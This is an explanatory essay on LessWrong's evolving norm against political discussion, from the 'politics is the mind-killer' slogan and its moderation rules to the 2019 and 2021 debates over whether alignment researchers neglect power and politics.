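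The downvoting drove people away. One target said he was reading LessWrong less and posting much less, though he wasn't sure the votes were the only reason. Another had moved to Facebook, where she found more support, and said that Eugine_Nier's manner would have repelled women and minorities even without the votes. In *Downvote stalkers*, a user wrote that several people at meetups said they had stopped posting after a mass downvoting and now commented only on Scott Alexander's blog. This is the indirect effect that critics of the norm describe, but one hostile voter caused much of it. The political subjects in the complaints were gender, sexuality and race, and none of the complaints mentioned government agencies or AI policy.

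Some users worried that banning Eugine_Nier would look political. One thought he had probably been a target of the downvoting, but still hesitated to silence someone who didn't share his politics. Another said there had been two attempts to suppress opinions on LessWrong: Eugine_Nier's downvoting, which had worked for a few months, and repeated calls to remove politically incorrect speech, which had failed.

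Sotala soon gave up the job. Three more people had asked him to investigate downvoting, and he was visiting the site less because he dreaded such requests. When users discussed what rules his successor should enforce, one proposed bans on advocating violence, on mass downvoting and on posts that a moderator judged unhelpful, but not on politics. Another user mentioned in passing that LessWrong had a "weaker norm" against political drama, and complained that a recent discussion of violence in Gaza hadn't been productive. The custom was still unwritten, and people were evidently still discussing politics.

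### "Politics is hard mode"

On 21 July 2014 Rob Bensinger, a LessWrong contributor, suggested replacing "politics is the mind-killer" with "politics is hard mode," after the most difficult setting in a video game. The new phrase keeps Yudkowsky's warning that people reason badly about politics, but implies that they can improve with practice. It also removes an insult, since users had begun calling opponents "mind-killed," and people who cared about politics could take the old slogan to mean that their minds were already gone. Bensinger's post had 72 points in the list of links under *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, less than a quarter of the essay's score. The change was also smaller in practice than it sounds. Beginners usually start a game on an easier setting, so a user who adopted the new phrase could still tell newcomers to leave politics until later.

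## The front-page rule and the 2019 proposal to relax it

The team that rebuilt LessWrong in 2017 wrote down the norm against political argument and appointed moderators to enforce it. The new moderators, who included Sotala and Bensinger, could see who had cast each vote. In 2014, Sotala had needed a developer to give him that information. The moderators also began sorting posts into front page and personal blog, so that they could limit a political post's audience without deleting it.

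### How moderators sort posts

A post starts on its writer's personal blog, the writer's own section of the site. A moderator then decides whether the post fits the front-page guidelines and guesses whether its comments will too, so a calm post on a subject that usually starts fights may stay on the personal blog. If the moderator promotes the post, everyone who opens the home page can see it. Otherwise, readers have to visit the writer's page, subscribe to the writer, or change a setting that hides personal blog posts.

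Ruby Bloom, one of the moderators, explained the two classes in a guide dated 31 May 2019 on LessWrong's *Site Meta* page. Bloom welcomed posts on almost any topic. If the comments on a personal blog post became especially political or unproductive, moderators might hide them from the home page's feed of recent discussion, mainly so that newcomers wouldn't see them first. The team reserved the right to remove a post that seriously threatened the site's values, but expected to do so extremely rarely.

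Posts kept off the home page could lose much of their audience. In January 2021 a moderator said that many longtime members didn't realize the home page was hiding posts from them, and that some had complained of missing posts they wanted. One reader in the same discussion was surprised to learn that there was a button for personal blog posts. The moderator suggested that instead of hiding these posts, the software should subtract 50 points when ranking them. A post with 80 points would then rank as if it had 30, and readers could in effect overrule the moderators by voting for it in large numbers.

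### The written rules, 2017 to 2026

In its guidelines for the 2017 open beta, LessWrong asked writers to keep "hot-button political issues" to a minimum on the front page. It also asked them to limit talk about the LessWrong community, subjects already widely discussed in public, and things of fleeting importance, such as a politician's recent actions. A separate list of forbidden things included harassment and spam, but not politics. The team explained that politicized issues spread fast and crowd out other subjects, that strong feelings make it harder for people to reach agreement, and that these discussions often start from a news story rather than a lasting insight. The team didn't define a hot-button issue and didn't want users to argue about the definition.

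The written rule was narrower than the custom some users had described in 2012. One reader noticed the difference and asked whether the team had meant to stop discouraging politics in general. Another replied that economics and voting systems were clearly political but useful topics for the site, whereas a post on race, gender or Donald Trump would have to be exceptional. A member of the team agreed. So from the beginning, the rule allowed front-page posts on how legislatures or regulators work, as long as they avoided current controversies.

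As an extra precaution for the 2020 presidential election, LessWrong's moderators warned in *Mod Notice about Election Discussion*, dated 29 January 2020, that they might hide posts about the election from the home page, the feed of recent discussion and even the page that lists all posts. They conceded that Yudkowsky's essay had turned into "a norm a bit more expansive than the original post suggests". But they argued that political examples make a discussion harder, and that political discussion attracts the wrong people and drives away those who find politics dull or fear for their reputations.

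The worry is that political discussion would attract the wrong people through a feedback loop. Suppose a forum's first users care only about rationality. People who care 80 percent about rationality and 20 percent about politics then join, which does no harm while everyone talks about rationality. But once the newcomers start discussing politics with each other, they attract people whose interests are 60 percent rationality and 40 percent politics, and the proportion keeps shifting toward politics.

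Nobody in the comments could point to an earlier election-year invasion of LessWrong. One user had searched for traces of one and found little, and another remembered only isolated offenders. A defender of the notice thought the site had more or less banned politics during the previous election, before it had personal blogs, so the new freedom to post about politics created a new danger. Another user remembered people voluntarily following an unwritten norm rather than a ban, and had found some election talk in the archives. Another commenter predicted that if the warning worked, everyone would say afterward that it had been unnecessary.

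*Avoid Unnecessarily Political Examples*, a post from January 2021, reprints Yudkowsky's 2007 essay under a title that matches its main practical advice, because people remember titles better than qualifications. Like thomblake in 2012, the writer thought the norm had gone further than the essay. The writer declined to say whether the result was good or bad, but endorsed the arrangement that allowed politics on the site but not on the front page. A commenter offered another explanation, that telling someone "politics is the mind-killer" is politer than telling them they aren't rational enough to discuss it.

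Another commenter asked why the front page nevertheless carried Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly Covid-19 updates. Mowshowitz had called for an end to the World Health Organization (WHO) and described New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, as the second-worst person. Oliver Habryka, who leads the LessWrong team, agreed that the updates broke the guidelines. He had made a temporary exception in December 2020 because infections were rising and he wanted readers to have basic guidance. He still kept most other Covid news off the front page. The commenter replied that the rules now applied to everyone except favored members, and that promoting the updates looked like endorsing Mowshowitz's political demands. A moderator shared the discomfort. He said that Mowshowitz had toned down the most extreme passages, but that making the rest neutral would take him about ten times the effort.

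This exception counts against the idea that LessWrong shut out complaints about failing institutions, since its moderators gave their most visible spot to a writer who wanted to abolish or drastically reform the WHO. But Mowshowitz was very popular and the moderators were willing to negotiate with him over his wording, advantages that an unknown writer with the same opinion could not have counted on.

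In August 2021, LessWrong published a short summary of its norms called "Political Prerequisites." Under these norms, people should read a set of essays before discussing politics on the site, and should be extra careful and charitable when they do. Moderators don't promote posts driven by recent news, a category that includes much of mainstream politics, so mostly longtime readers will see them. LessWrong advises newcomers who came to weigh in on a recent political dispute to start with other topics. These norms make Bensinger's "hard mode" site policy. The page had the same wording in September 2026.

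In a later comment, Habryka said that the team had discouraged posts on US politics for many years but stopped because politics had become more relevant to what many users were trying to achieve. The front page still excludes such posts unless their writers try hard to make them timeless and nonpartisan. In December 2025 the moderators added guidance on posts that rally readers to a cause.

### "Political" or "not timeless"

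The moderators haven't always agreed on why a political post should stay off the front page. Their disagreement became public over a post about the economic incentive for "wokism," a usually disparaging word for left-wing activism on race, gender and identity. One moderator put the post on the front page. Raemon, who in 2012 had called the taboo one of the best things about LessWrong, moved it back to the writer's personal blog and explained why in the comments.

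Raemon pointed out that highly divisive topics belonged on personal blogs under the site's published guidance, and that the software still had a label with an instruction to avoid political topics. He thought the post clearly broke that rule. But Habryka and Bloom had come to think the front page should exclude only posts that would soon go out of date. Habryka said he had always intended this, and that colleagues had inadvertently introduced the ban on politics as they passed the message along. Raemon saw the appeal of judging posts by timelessness alone, but thought that in practice the special rule about politics was too important to lose. He was in the minority, and argued that the team should at least announce a change before acting on it.

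The writer asked whether there was a respectful way to share an analysis that crossed into politics. Raemon said a personal blog was a fine place for it. To reach the front page, the writer should explain why the question would still matter in ten years under the timelessness test, or work harder to direct readers' attention away from the conflict under Raemon's test. Raemon thought the comments had suffered because newcomers found the post on the front page and took part without noticing their own assumptions.

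The choice of test made little difference here, because Habryka didn't think the post was timeless either. It would make a difference for a post on whether governments should own the companies that build the most powerful AI. That question will probably still matter in ten years, so the post would pass Habryka's test. But the question also divides left from right, so a moderator using Raemon's test might keep the post off the front page however carefully it was argued. A post on why inspectors lose their independence over time should pass both tests. Much of the analysis that critics of the norm want is like this second example, and the written rules did little to obstruct it.

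### The Effective Altruism Forum's policy

The EA Forum, a discussion site for the movement to find the most effective ways of doing good, has a similar system but doesn't require front-page posts to be timeless. Its moderators judge political posts by their partisanship and their relevance to the movement's main causes. They keep a post on the writer's personal blog if it supports or opposes a candidate, or even neutrally asks for opinions about one. They do the same with policy questions that have little connection to the main causes. A post on a policy directly connected to those causes can go on the front page, and so can a general method for scoring candidates.

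One user objected that relevance can be indirect. Some people believe, for example, that ending animal exploitation requires changing the economic system, and moderators might treat their arguments about economics as off topic. The same could happen to someone who thinks AI safety depends on reforming the civil service.

In *Politics and the EA Forum*, Rendall (2024) described breaking the rule on US election day with a post that compared the presidential candidates on five subjects, including AI governance and nuclear war, and urged readers to vote for one of them. The post had 23 points after an hour. Shortly afterward the moderators moved it to his personal blog, and it began to attract less attention. Rendall found it troubling that effective altruists, of all people, might be unable to discuss such an important event rationally.

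Habryka, commenting as a user of the forum, defended the decision, saying that few topics are as hard to discuss rationally as US partisan politics and that the forum discouraged the subject without banning it. Neel Nanda agreed, and doubted that votes would separate good political posts from bad ones, because people also upvote righteous anger. Others asked why the forum gave full visibility to bitter disputes about its own community. When one user asked for examples of political discussions that had harmed the forum, another replied that the discussions had been quite civil, but perhaps only because of the policy. Like LessWrong's moderators before the 2020 election, the forum's moderators couldn't tell from the calm whether the rule was working or unnecessary.

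A commenter named Jason pointed out that the forum's parent organization was a US charity, and that US law limits what charities may do in elections. Those limits would be a reason to demote Rendall's post however well people discussed it.

### Wei Dai's case for discussing actual issues

A post about a political dispute had the best chance of reaching LessWrong's front page if it didn't argue the dispute itself. A blogger named Jacob asked about the standard after a moderator left one of his posts on his personal blog. The moderator said the team considered whether a post tried to explain something or to persuade readers, and whether it would attract people who enjoy the culture war for its own sake. He pointed to a front-page post as a model. It contrasted people who judge an idea in isolation with people who insist on its context, and it helped readers understand the culture war without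 drawing them into it. Jacob said he was discouraged partly because he didn't know what the standards were, though he also blamed his own laziness.

Wei Dai (2019) criticized this approach in *Against Premature Abstraction of Political Issues*. He had asked why a post was being downvoted. The user romeostevensit, who hadn't downvoted it, replied that such conversations attract people who argue in bad faith, and that he would rather people discussed the general pattern without mentioning object-level beliefs such as social justice. Dai thought the worry was reasonable and suggested showing political posts only to logged-in users with enough karma. But he said that people working on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future, would have to discuss actual political issues at some point and needed somewhere to practice.

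Dai's main argument was that finding the right general description of a problem takes work, and that if only the writer knows which case prompted it, nobody else can help or notice a mistake. His example was the 2009 dispute over offensive comments, in which three experienced users had tried to describe the general problem before he did. He doubted that anyone could have made that progress if most readers hadn't been allowed to see the comments.

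People also tend to bring up a political subject because they already feel strongly about it. They find an abstraction that seems to fit, then use it to argue for the conclusion they wanted. Readers who can't see the original case have trouble noticing this. If the abstraction is wrong, the stated argument may have little to do with the writer's real reasons, and refuting it won't change the writer's mind. The discussion can stall even when the writer is right about the original case. As Dai put it, everyone agrees that hidden agendas are bad, but a norm of discussing politics only at the meta level encourages them.

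Suppose a man thinks an agency is failing to inspect AI laboratories because its staff hope to get jobs there. He doesn't want to name the agency, so he writes a post arguing that inspectors go easy on future employers. Readers answer with counterexamples from banking, but he defends his theory stubbornly because he knows the inspections aren't happening. A reader who knew which agency he meant might have told him that it employs two inspectors and can't pay for their travel. The actual cause was a lack of state capacity, but nobody could correct him because the post didn't name the agency.

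One user had seen this pattern in disagreements among nearby organizations. Alice and Bob disagree, Alice decides that Bob must not understand some principle, and she writes a long post explaining it. The post is usually useful, but the principle usually wasn't what they disagreed about. On a different occasion, another user complained that an abstract argument was sound but didn't fit the case people were applying it to. The user believed that LessWrong didn't allow discussion of the case, and found the meta level too vague to express the objection. A moderator answered that people could generally write about politics on their personal blogs. The user had therefore stayed silent about something the rules allowed. Critics of the norm suspect this kind of self-censorship but can seldom document it.

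The moderators linked to Dai's post in their election notice a month later, but drew the opposite lesson. They wrote that political examples make it harder to agree on the right abstractions, so people should discuss the abstractions directly. A defender of the notice gave an example. Someone who wants to show that political factions often divide over facts more than over values could imagine one faction that thinks vanilla ice cream causes cancer and another that doesn't, because they differ in how far they trust research paid for by agricultural companies. If the example used real factions, readers would probably argue about which one was right.

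The ice cream example works because its inventor already knows what it should illustrate. Yudkowsky's original advice was for teachers, who also know what they want to illustrate. Dai was concerned with people who have a real problem and don't yet know what general pattern it belongs to. An invented example can't help them, since it contains only what its inventor put in. Anyone trying to find out why a particular government can't control a technology has the kind of problem Dai described, and has to risk a political argument.

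### Evan Hubinger and the fear of guilt by association

Dai had invited objections to his proposal to relax the norm, and the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger raised one about reputation rather than reasoning ability. Hubinger wanted to discuss AI safety on LessWrong without people associating him with political views he might not share. He argued that people would make that association if the site became known for politics, and that this alone was reason to keep a strong norm against political discussion.

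Dai conceded that this was probably a dealbreaker for many people, and perhaps for him. But he thought existential risk was "inherently political," and that the movement was bound to conflict with other people's politics as it grew. He asked how things could turn out well if its members were still naive about politics by then. He said that if anyone could describe a good outcome in which LessWrong kept the norm, he might work toward that instead.

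Hubinger proposed that people learn about politics by talking in person. He acknowledged that this would be hard for anyone far from a place like the San Francisco Bay Area, where many community members live. When Dai asked how much progress they would lose, Hubinger said that moving AI safety research offline would slow it a good deal, but moving politics offline would lose no progress because online political arguments turn into contests of persuasion that don't lead to the truth. He later stressed that he was against discussing hot-button issues online, not against thinking about them.

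Dai answered that the 2009 dispute had taken place online and turned out well. Hubinger asked whether the dispute had helped AI safety, and guessed that it had hurt the field by linking it to political drama. Dai thought it had been a distraction at first but had probably helped in the long run by sparing users later fights. Neither had evidence beyond his own impression. The only direct testimony came from a user who had stopped mentioning LessWrong offline, largely because of its political baggage from several years earlier. That supports Hubinger's fear, but one person's account doesn't show how common the reaction was.

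Another user thought the slogan had helped LessWrong because, along with the site's poor public image and reputation as a cult, it had kept the site from mattering to anyone with a political agenda. This protection could last only while powerful people took no interest in AI risk, and Dai was asking what would happen once they did.

Zack Davis, a LessWrong writer, criticized Hubinger's distinction between academic and political subjects. He said that what counts as political depends on the time and place, since astronomy was political in Rome in 1632 but not in Berkeley in 2019. He argued that a community that can't get the right answer when a subject becomes political would have been wrong about the motion of the Earth, and he doubted that it could solve AI alignment. In a later post, he compared the norm to a calculator built for people with a superstitious fear of the number 13.

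One reader found the comparison reassuring. If a calculator works properly except that it displays an error whenever the answer is 13, people computing cosines will never notice, because a cosine is never 13. Similarly, the reader argued, people studying AI would rarely need an answer on a forbidden subject. Davis replied that 13 can also be an intermediate result. A calculator that refuses to add 6 and 7 can't compute (6 + 7) + 1 either, although the answer is 14. Another user added that the first reader was assuming someone already understood addition, and that people still working out the rules from examples could go badly wrong if they couldn't see some of them. The user also thought the nature of politics might be relevant to how advanced AI arrives.

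How much this matters depends on the kind of AI research. A mathematician proving a theorem about how a neural network learns will almost never need an opinion on a party or a president, so she can work well under a norm against political argument. Someone studying whether competing governments would honor an agreement to slow AI development needs political judgments at nearly every step. If LessWrong's norm did damage, it should be worst in this second kind of research.

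Another participant told Dai that he could learn politics elsewhere, by working for a party or a member of parliament, helping with a campaign, or joining the European Union's online forum on AI. Dai said he had joined places where he could observe politics or take part in it, but people there lacked the background, such as basic game theory, to discuss it the way he wanted. He thought he needed both experience and discussion. For example, a campaign volunteer who sees a bill fail in committee may need help working out whether the next one will fail for the same reason.

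### Separate venues

Users had already tried moving political argument somewhere else. The best-known case began on the Reddit forum for Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander's blog. According to one user, the forum's members first confined all culture-war discussion to a single thread and later had to move the thread to its own forum, r/TheMotte. Effective altruists also had a Facebook group for discussing politics. One participant in the 2019 debate hadn't watched either group long enough to judge the results, but thought both were too different from LessWrong in culture and membership to replace a discussion there.

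Davis was happy to send political arguments to r/TheMotte, but he thought Hubinger's demand for offline conversation would do far more harm, because other people can't read or link to those conversations. A skeptic took a quick look at r/TheMotte and concluded that the community would have been no more wrong on any major issue if nobody had posted there. Even if that's true, it's weak evidence against Dai's proposal, because people went to r/TheMotte mainly to argue about the culture war, while Dai wanted those who worked on existential risk to practice on the political problems they would eventually face. Another user wanted any new venue to have its own domain and usernames that nobody could trace back to LessWrong, so that the community could cut all ties if things went badly. That might have satisfied Hubinger, but it would also have made it hard for anyone who learned something useful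 about politics there to get credit for it among AI researchers.

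## The 2021 dispute over whether alignment researchers neglect power

Wei Dai warned in 2019 that people working on existential risk would someday need political skills they had never practiced. On 1 June 2021, Andrew Critch argued in *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot in our collective* that this neglect had already done harm. He said that LessWrong readers and effective altruists had become biased against thinking about power, particularly among and around AI systems, and he named Yudkowsky's 2007 essay as one possible cause.

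Critch is a mathematician who, according to the introduction to the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, cofounded the Center for Applied Rationality and worked as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky cofounded MIRI, a nonprofit that was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. Critch therefore knew the community from the inside and could report firsthand on what some influential people had chosen not to discuss.

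Critch's main concern was what he calls multi/multi dynamics, meaning bargaining and competition among many people or groups and the many AI systems that act for them. Suppose two hospitals each have an AI that orders medicine, and a drug runs short. Each AI buys all it can, as its hospital wants, so both hospitals end up with more than they need and patients at a third go without. Making the AIs more obedient wouldn't help, because both already did what their hospitals wanted. He had argued in several posts, and in a paper with David Krueger, that people who worry about human extinction should pay more attention to these interactions.

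Critch had found LessWrong readers harder to convince of this than ethically minded AI researchers with no ties to the community. More than one reader had told him privately that a community so careful about its reasoning would have noticed if the subject mattered, or that the outside researchers who cared about it were reasoning badly. Critch suspected that the community was biased, rather than the outside researchers. He labeled each part of his post by how well he could support it, and labeled this part "personal experience." His account is hard to interpret even if it's accurate, because LessWrong readers might also have been harder to convince if they knew more counterarguments.

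### Silence about whose values AI would serve

Critch said that influential people in the community had for a time deliberately avoided discussing competition over AI, and that he had sometimes done so too. They feared that if business and political leaders started asking whose values a powerful AI would serve, those leaders would go to war over the answer, ideologically or physically. At the time, the Singularity Institute accounted for a large share of public discussion about the future of AI, so its members had some reason to think their words could have this effect.

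If two rival governments each expect the first powerful AI to serve only the country that builds it, each has a strong reason to build it first and to skip safety checks that would slow it down. If both expect it to serve everyone, it matters much less who builds it, and both can wait. Someone who publicly asks whose side the AI will be on may push the governments toward expecting it to serve only its builder.

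Yudkowsky had already given part of this reasoning in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), his proposal for an AI that would act on humanity's considered wishes. One stated aim is to avoid giving people "a motive" to "fight over the initial dynamic," the process the AI starts with. He calls the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no bigger vote than anyone else. If an adviser told him to make the AI obey the adviser, he would delete the adviser's name and ask what general policy was left. He concedes, however, that the programmers' choices would make huge differences.

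In the same essay, Yudkowsky says people sometimes asked him what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI. He replied that he worried more about brilliant, well-intentioned university researchers with venture capital, because they were far more likely to build one first and the result would be just as fatal. He thought it was critical to remember this, because otherwise the question gave people an excuse to go back to "screaming about politics," which feels like progress to a mind that evolved in a small tribe. *What I Think, If Not Why* likewise says that good intentions are common and easy to have, and that safe researchers stand out by how well they understand the technical danger.

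So the community had not ignored the question of whose values an AI should serve. Its published answer was that the AI should serve everyone's. But this answer removes the motive to fight only if rivals believe the builders will keep their promise. A design for an AI doesn't settle whether the Chinese government would believe such a promise from an American laboratory, or what kind of inspection might persuade it.

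Critch also quoted, with permission, something Yudkowsky had recently written in a semi-private group. Yudkowsky said that before Elon Musk became involved in AI, people concerned with alignment had a vague sense of common purpose. He called it "a fragile equilibrium" that he had to fight to support whenever "some wise fool sniffed and said 'Friendly to who?'" He held Musk partly responsible for destroying it, but said that somebody much weaker could have done the same, and inevitably would have.

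This is the best evidence in the dispute that someone discouraged talk about who would control AI. Critch admits taking part, and Yudkowsky, the most influential writer on the forum, describes resisting the question himself. Their stated motive was to prevent a race, whereas the 2007 essay warns that people reason badly about politics. Yudkowsky was already trying to keep people from fighting over AI three years before he wrote the essay, so the silence could easily have developed without it.

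By 2021 Critch thought the silence no longer served any purpose. Companies and governments were already competing, and avoiding the subject on LessWrong would not make OpenAI and DeepMind merge or make the US and Chinese governments retract what they had said about AI's importance. One commenter thought he was being too kind, saying it had been "blindingly obvious in 1995" that competition would help decide how AI turned out, and that trying to ignore this was not an innocent error. LessWrong has since published open discussions of the subject, including *Extreme power concentration*, which argues that rulers have always needed soldiers, who could refuse orders, and officials, who could stall, and that more loyal AI systems could end that need.

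### Questions that drew attention from extinction

Critch described a second source of resistance that came from his experience as a graduate student, mostly between 2010 and 2013. When he told other students that AI might wipe out humanity, many replied by asking who would decide how safe it should be, or whose values a safe AI would serve. He found that these questions almost always led the conversation away from extinction. Hardly anyone who asked them then discussed how people with different interests might work together to prevent extinction.

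He came to resist anyone who raised such questions. But by 2015 he had begun to think that competing interests would contribute to the danger, even at a technical level. When he said so to people who shared his worry about extinction, they seemed to react to him as he had once reacted to the students. He compared this to an immune response in which the body attacks something harmless because it resembles an earlier infection.

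The account is plausible, and unusual because the critic says he had the bias himself. But it rests on one man's memory of conversations, and he doesn't quote any of the later ones. It also doesn't involve the 2007 essay. An AI researcher who had never visited LessWrong could have developed the same impatience after enough of these conversations.

### Aversion to politics and the citation count

Critch agreed that the essay doesn't directly tell readers to avoid thinking about politics, but he worried about its effects. Someone who reads that people "go funny in the head" over politics, and isn't sure of being an exception, may avoid the subject as a precaution. Such people get no practice at political thinking, and their community will tend to attract and keep others who dislike politics or find it difficult.

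Critch labeled this argument "observation + speculation." He quantified the observation by adapting the h-index, which academics sometimes use to measure a researcher's influence. A researcher's h-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* of their papers have at least *h* citations each. Critch applied the idea to a single essay by using the karma of the posts that cite it. He found 32 LessWrong posts that cited the 2007 essay and had at least 32 karma each, giving the essay a "LessWrong h-index" of 32. A few very popular posts can't produce a high figure, because a post with 500 karma counts no more than one with 40.

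Readers can check Critch's figure against the list of links under *Politics is the Mind-Killer*. In a 2026 copy of the list, 37 LessWrong posts older than Critch's have at least 32 points, and those posts have an h-index of 35. Later votes on old posts could explain the small difference from his figure. Critch's count therefore holds up, and it shows that the writers of many well-liked posts knew the essay and expected their readers to know it.

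The citation count doesn't show how the 37 posts used "Politics is the mind-killer" or whether they agreed with it. None of their titles mentions AI, and they concern subjects such as cryonics, meditation and how to take offense less easily. Two of the posts, thomblake's complaint from 2012 and Bensinger's "Politics is hard mode," criticize the slogan. Another takes elections seriously, comparing voting to giving thousands of dollars to charity. Two more are an introduction to the site and a reading list.

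Critch also didn't give the figure for essays unrelated to politics, so a reader can't tell whether 32 is high for a famous essay by Yudkowsky. Of the 37 posts, 27 date from 2013 or earlier, so the count reflects LessWrong's first years more than the alignment researchers Critch was addressing in 2021. The number measures how well known the essay was, and it leaves out anyone the essay discouraged from writing about politics.

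Critch also linked to a 2019 post whose writer said the essay had put him off politics for years. The writer expected to have some influence over policy in at least one field, and thought he would have sought it sooner if he hadn't read the essay. He mostly blamed himself for reading it carelessly. This is a clear case of the essay leading someone to avoid politics, though he did not connect it with AI. Critch added that at least five people he respected in the community had told him they find it hard to think about topics on which friends or colleagues disagree with them. That might explain a dislike of politics, but they could have had the same difficulty before they heard of LessWrong.

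### MIRI's choice of one AI and one principal

The remaining cause Critch gave was a research decision. In 2015, MIRI published "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests," a technical agenda on making a single AI do what a single principal wants. Critch thought this was a reasonable place to start, because mathematicians learn to approach a confusing problem through its simplest nontrivial example. In the hospital example, this meant asking how one hospital could get its AI to order the right medicine at all, and leaving the shortage for later.

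Critch said anyone can verify that MIRI framed the problem this way, but he labeled his account of what happened next as speculation. At the time, prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng were comparing worries about advanced AI to worries about overpopulation on Mars. MIRI's supporters focused on explaining that a powerful AI might not do what people want, and seldom went on to explain that people would also disagree about how to use it. Critch thought they may have defended MIRI's framing so often that they began to treat the simple case as the whole problem.

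He also noted influences in the other direction, including Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* and a highly technical 2015 MIRI paper on reflective oracles, which is relevant to how AI systems can reason about each other. He doubted that the paper had much effect on the wider community, and a commenter said they hadn't seen anyone mention it in years.

Critch thought another habit also contributed. People often ignore a problem, and tell themselves it isn't real, until someone shows them what a solution might look like. MIRI had met this reaction for years when it tried to interest others in alignment. Critch believed cooperation among AI systems was now in the same position, and hoped *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a 2020 paper by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, would help by setting out questions researchers could work on. He said the technical blind spot might already be starting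 to shrink.

A commenter found the research explanation more convincing than Critch did. He pointed out that most fields study the simple case first, and that game theorists have written more about the Prisoner's Dilemma than about the Stag Hunt, which he considered more complicated. He thought that people taking this normal habit slightly too far could explain the whole reaction, especially on a forum with many laypeople. He still shared Critch's impression that the community was biased against politics. He also noticed that LessWrong readers like posts about voting systems, which are openly political, and reasoned that they should be able to accept multi/multi research, which is less political.

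### Christiano's distinction

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who was setting up the Alignment Research Center (ARC), replied that Critch had conflated two activities, which he defined in a later comment. The first is thinking about how conflict works and how it keeps people from getting things that everyone wants. The second is thinking about how particular actions shift the balance of power and how one ought to shift it. Each includes choosing priorities based on that thinking. He said the alignment community does a lot of the first and traditionally avoids the second.

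A treaty might limit how much computing power each country may use to train an AI. A researcher who asks how the signatories could check on each other, so that neither has to race, is studying conflict, but one who supports or opposes the treaty based on whether it would leave China or the United States stronger is trying to shift the balance of power.

Christiano thought Critch's causes mostly explained why people avoid power struggles. He said LessWrong users cite the 2007 essay against people who start doing politics, but seldom against people who think other people's politics might destroy the world. He allowed that the essay might also discourage thinking about conflict, but said Critch had not made the case that it does. A comment in *It was actually Lesswrong which made me realize politics is mostly bunk* supports this reading. The commenter says the slogan was meant to prevent displays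 of tribal loyalty, not to keep rationalists out of political careers.

He also said that most alignment researchers readily agree that rivalry among companies or countries could lead to a misaligned AI, and that many make the argument themselves. He said they resist when someone who seems eager to start fighting insists that the important question is who will be in charge. In his experience, such questions derail conversations about alignment perhaps ten times as often as questions about the dynamics of conflict. His account fits what Critch remembered of graduate school. The two agreed on how the resistance arose but disagreed about whether it had spread to people who just wanted to understand the problem.

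Christiano read Yudkowsky's remark about Musk in the same way, as a complaint that Musk was acting to change which group gets power. That reading fits the part about Musk. But the "wise fool" in the same passage had only asked a question, and Yudkowsky says he had to defend the common purpose against the question too, so Critch's reading fits the text better on this point.

Anyone who draws this distinction also concedes more than it may seem. Christiano said the community avoids both trying to shift the balance of power and thinking about how actions shift it. Suppose the treaty would give a defense ministry authority over laboratories that a science ministry now supervises. The science ministry may try to block it. To anticipate this, someone who wants the treaty has to think about who gains and who loses power, even if they don't care which ministry wins. If alignment researchers seldom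 think about this, they lack some of the knowledge they would need to turn a good agreement on paper into a law.

Christiano himself neglected power deliberately. He preferred work that could benefit everyone, especially work that makes an outcome nobody wants less likely, and he said this view was somewhat unpopular among ethically minded AI researchers outside the community. He also worried that if people treated the study of conflict and the struggle for power as one subject, pressure to discuss who should have power would crowd out the separate work of learning how to align an AI. He was sympathetic to both activities, but thought additional work on conflict would do more good.

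### The estimates

Christiano compared the community with mainstream AI research to argue that the community doesn't neglect interaction among AI systems. He looked at the proceedings of NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine learning conference, and guessed that less than 2 percent of the work was about situations with more than one AI. He guessed 10 to 20 percent for effective altruists and rationalists, and said he would be surprised if any sensible count put it below 10. He included work on game theory among AI systems, alignment with several principals, bargaining, and designs that let one organization reassure another about what its AI will do. He added that these communities cared nearly as much about AI governance as about technical alignment.

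These percentages are Christiano's rough impressions. He said the comparison was hard to make and that he wasn't sure of the community's figure. He did not list the papers or posts he had in mind, so nobody can repeat the count. The two percentages also measure different things. NeurIPS has official proceedings that anyone can go through, while "the community" has no agreed membership, and Christiano included its discussions as well as its research.

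A percentage also doesn't show the total amount of work. If 2 percent of a conference's 2,000 papers covered a subject, and 15 percent of a small community's 100 substantial pieces of writing did, the community would be giving the subject a much larger share of its attention. But it would have produced only 15 pieces on the subject, compared with the conference's 40.

The figures also don't quite test Critch's original claim, which was that certain outside researchers were easier to *persuade* to take an interest in multi/multi problems. A conference full of papers on image recognition doesn't contradict that, because the researchers who wrote them may never have considered these problems and might be quite open to them. Still, Christiano's percentages are far enough apart that the community's would be higher even if he were off by a factor of two in both. Critch didn't dispute the comparison,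 and agreed that the community was "clearly over-performing" the average AI researcher in thinking about the future.

### Critch's rejoinder

Critch answered that he had meant to compare the community with people who are very skilled at gaining and using power, not with the average AI researcher. He argued that the average researcher will not decide what happens with AI, that these people will have much more influence over it, and that the community falls short of them. He thought its members mostly reacted to such skills with disdain, whether he mentioned particular people who had them or described the skills in general. He exempted Christiano, whom he knew to think about bargaining, and encouraged readers to work for him. His concern was with the average LessWrong reader and the average AI researcher interested in alignment.

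This standard makes sense for someone who wants to influence how governments handle AI, since a clever amateur may easily lose to a professional lobbyist, but it is a poor test of whether the norm did any harm. Mathematicians and programmers would probably know less about power than senior politicians even if no one had told them that politics is the mind-killer. A better test is to compare them with similar people who never encountered the norm, roughly mainstream AI researchers. The community did better by that comparison, as Critch agreed. This doesn't completely rule out harm, because people join LessWrong partly out of an interest in AI's future and might have done better still without the norm.

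Critch also suggested how an aversion to doing politics could become an aversion to thinking about it. He divided the subject into understanding how power works, working out which actions would be best given that understanding, and taking them. He said that many people in the community are very afraid of being manipulated, and that when they see someone act on an understanding of power, they feel manipulated and react with fear, anger or disgust. They then begin to avoid the understanding as well as the action.

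Suppose a researcher hears a colleague say that they should befriend a minister's adviser before a rival laboratory does. She finds this distasteful and starts to wonder whether the colleague's friendliness toward her is calculated too. A month later, someone sends her a report on which advisers the minister listens to. The sender doesn't ask her to do anything, but the report reminds her of the colleague, so she doesn't read it. When the minister drafts a rule about AI, she doesn't know which adviser to call.

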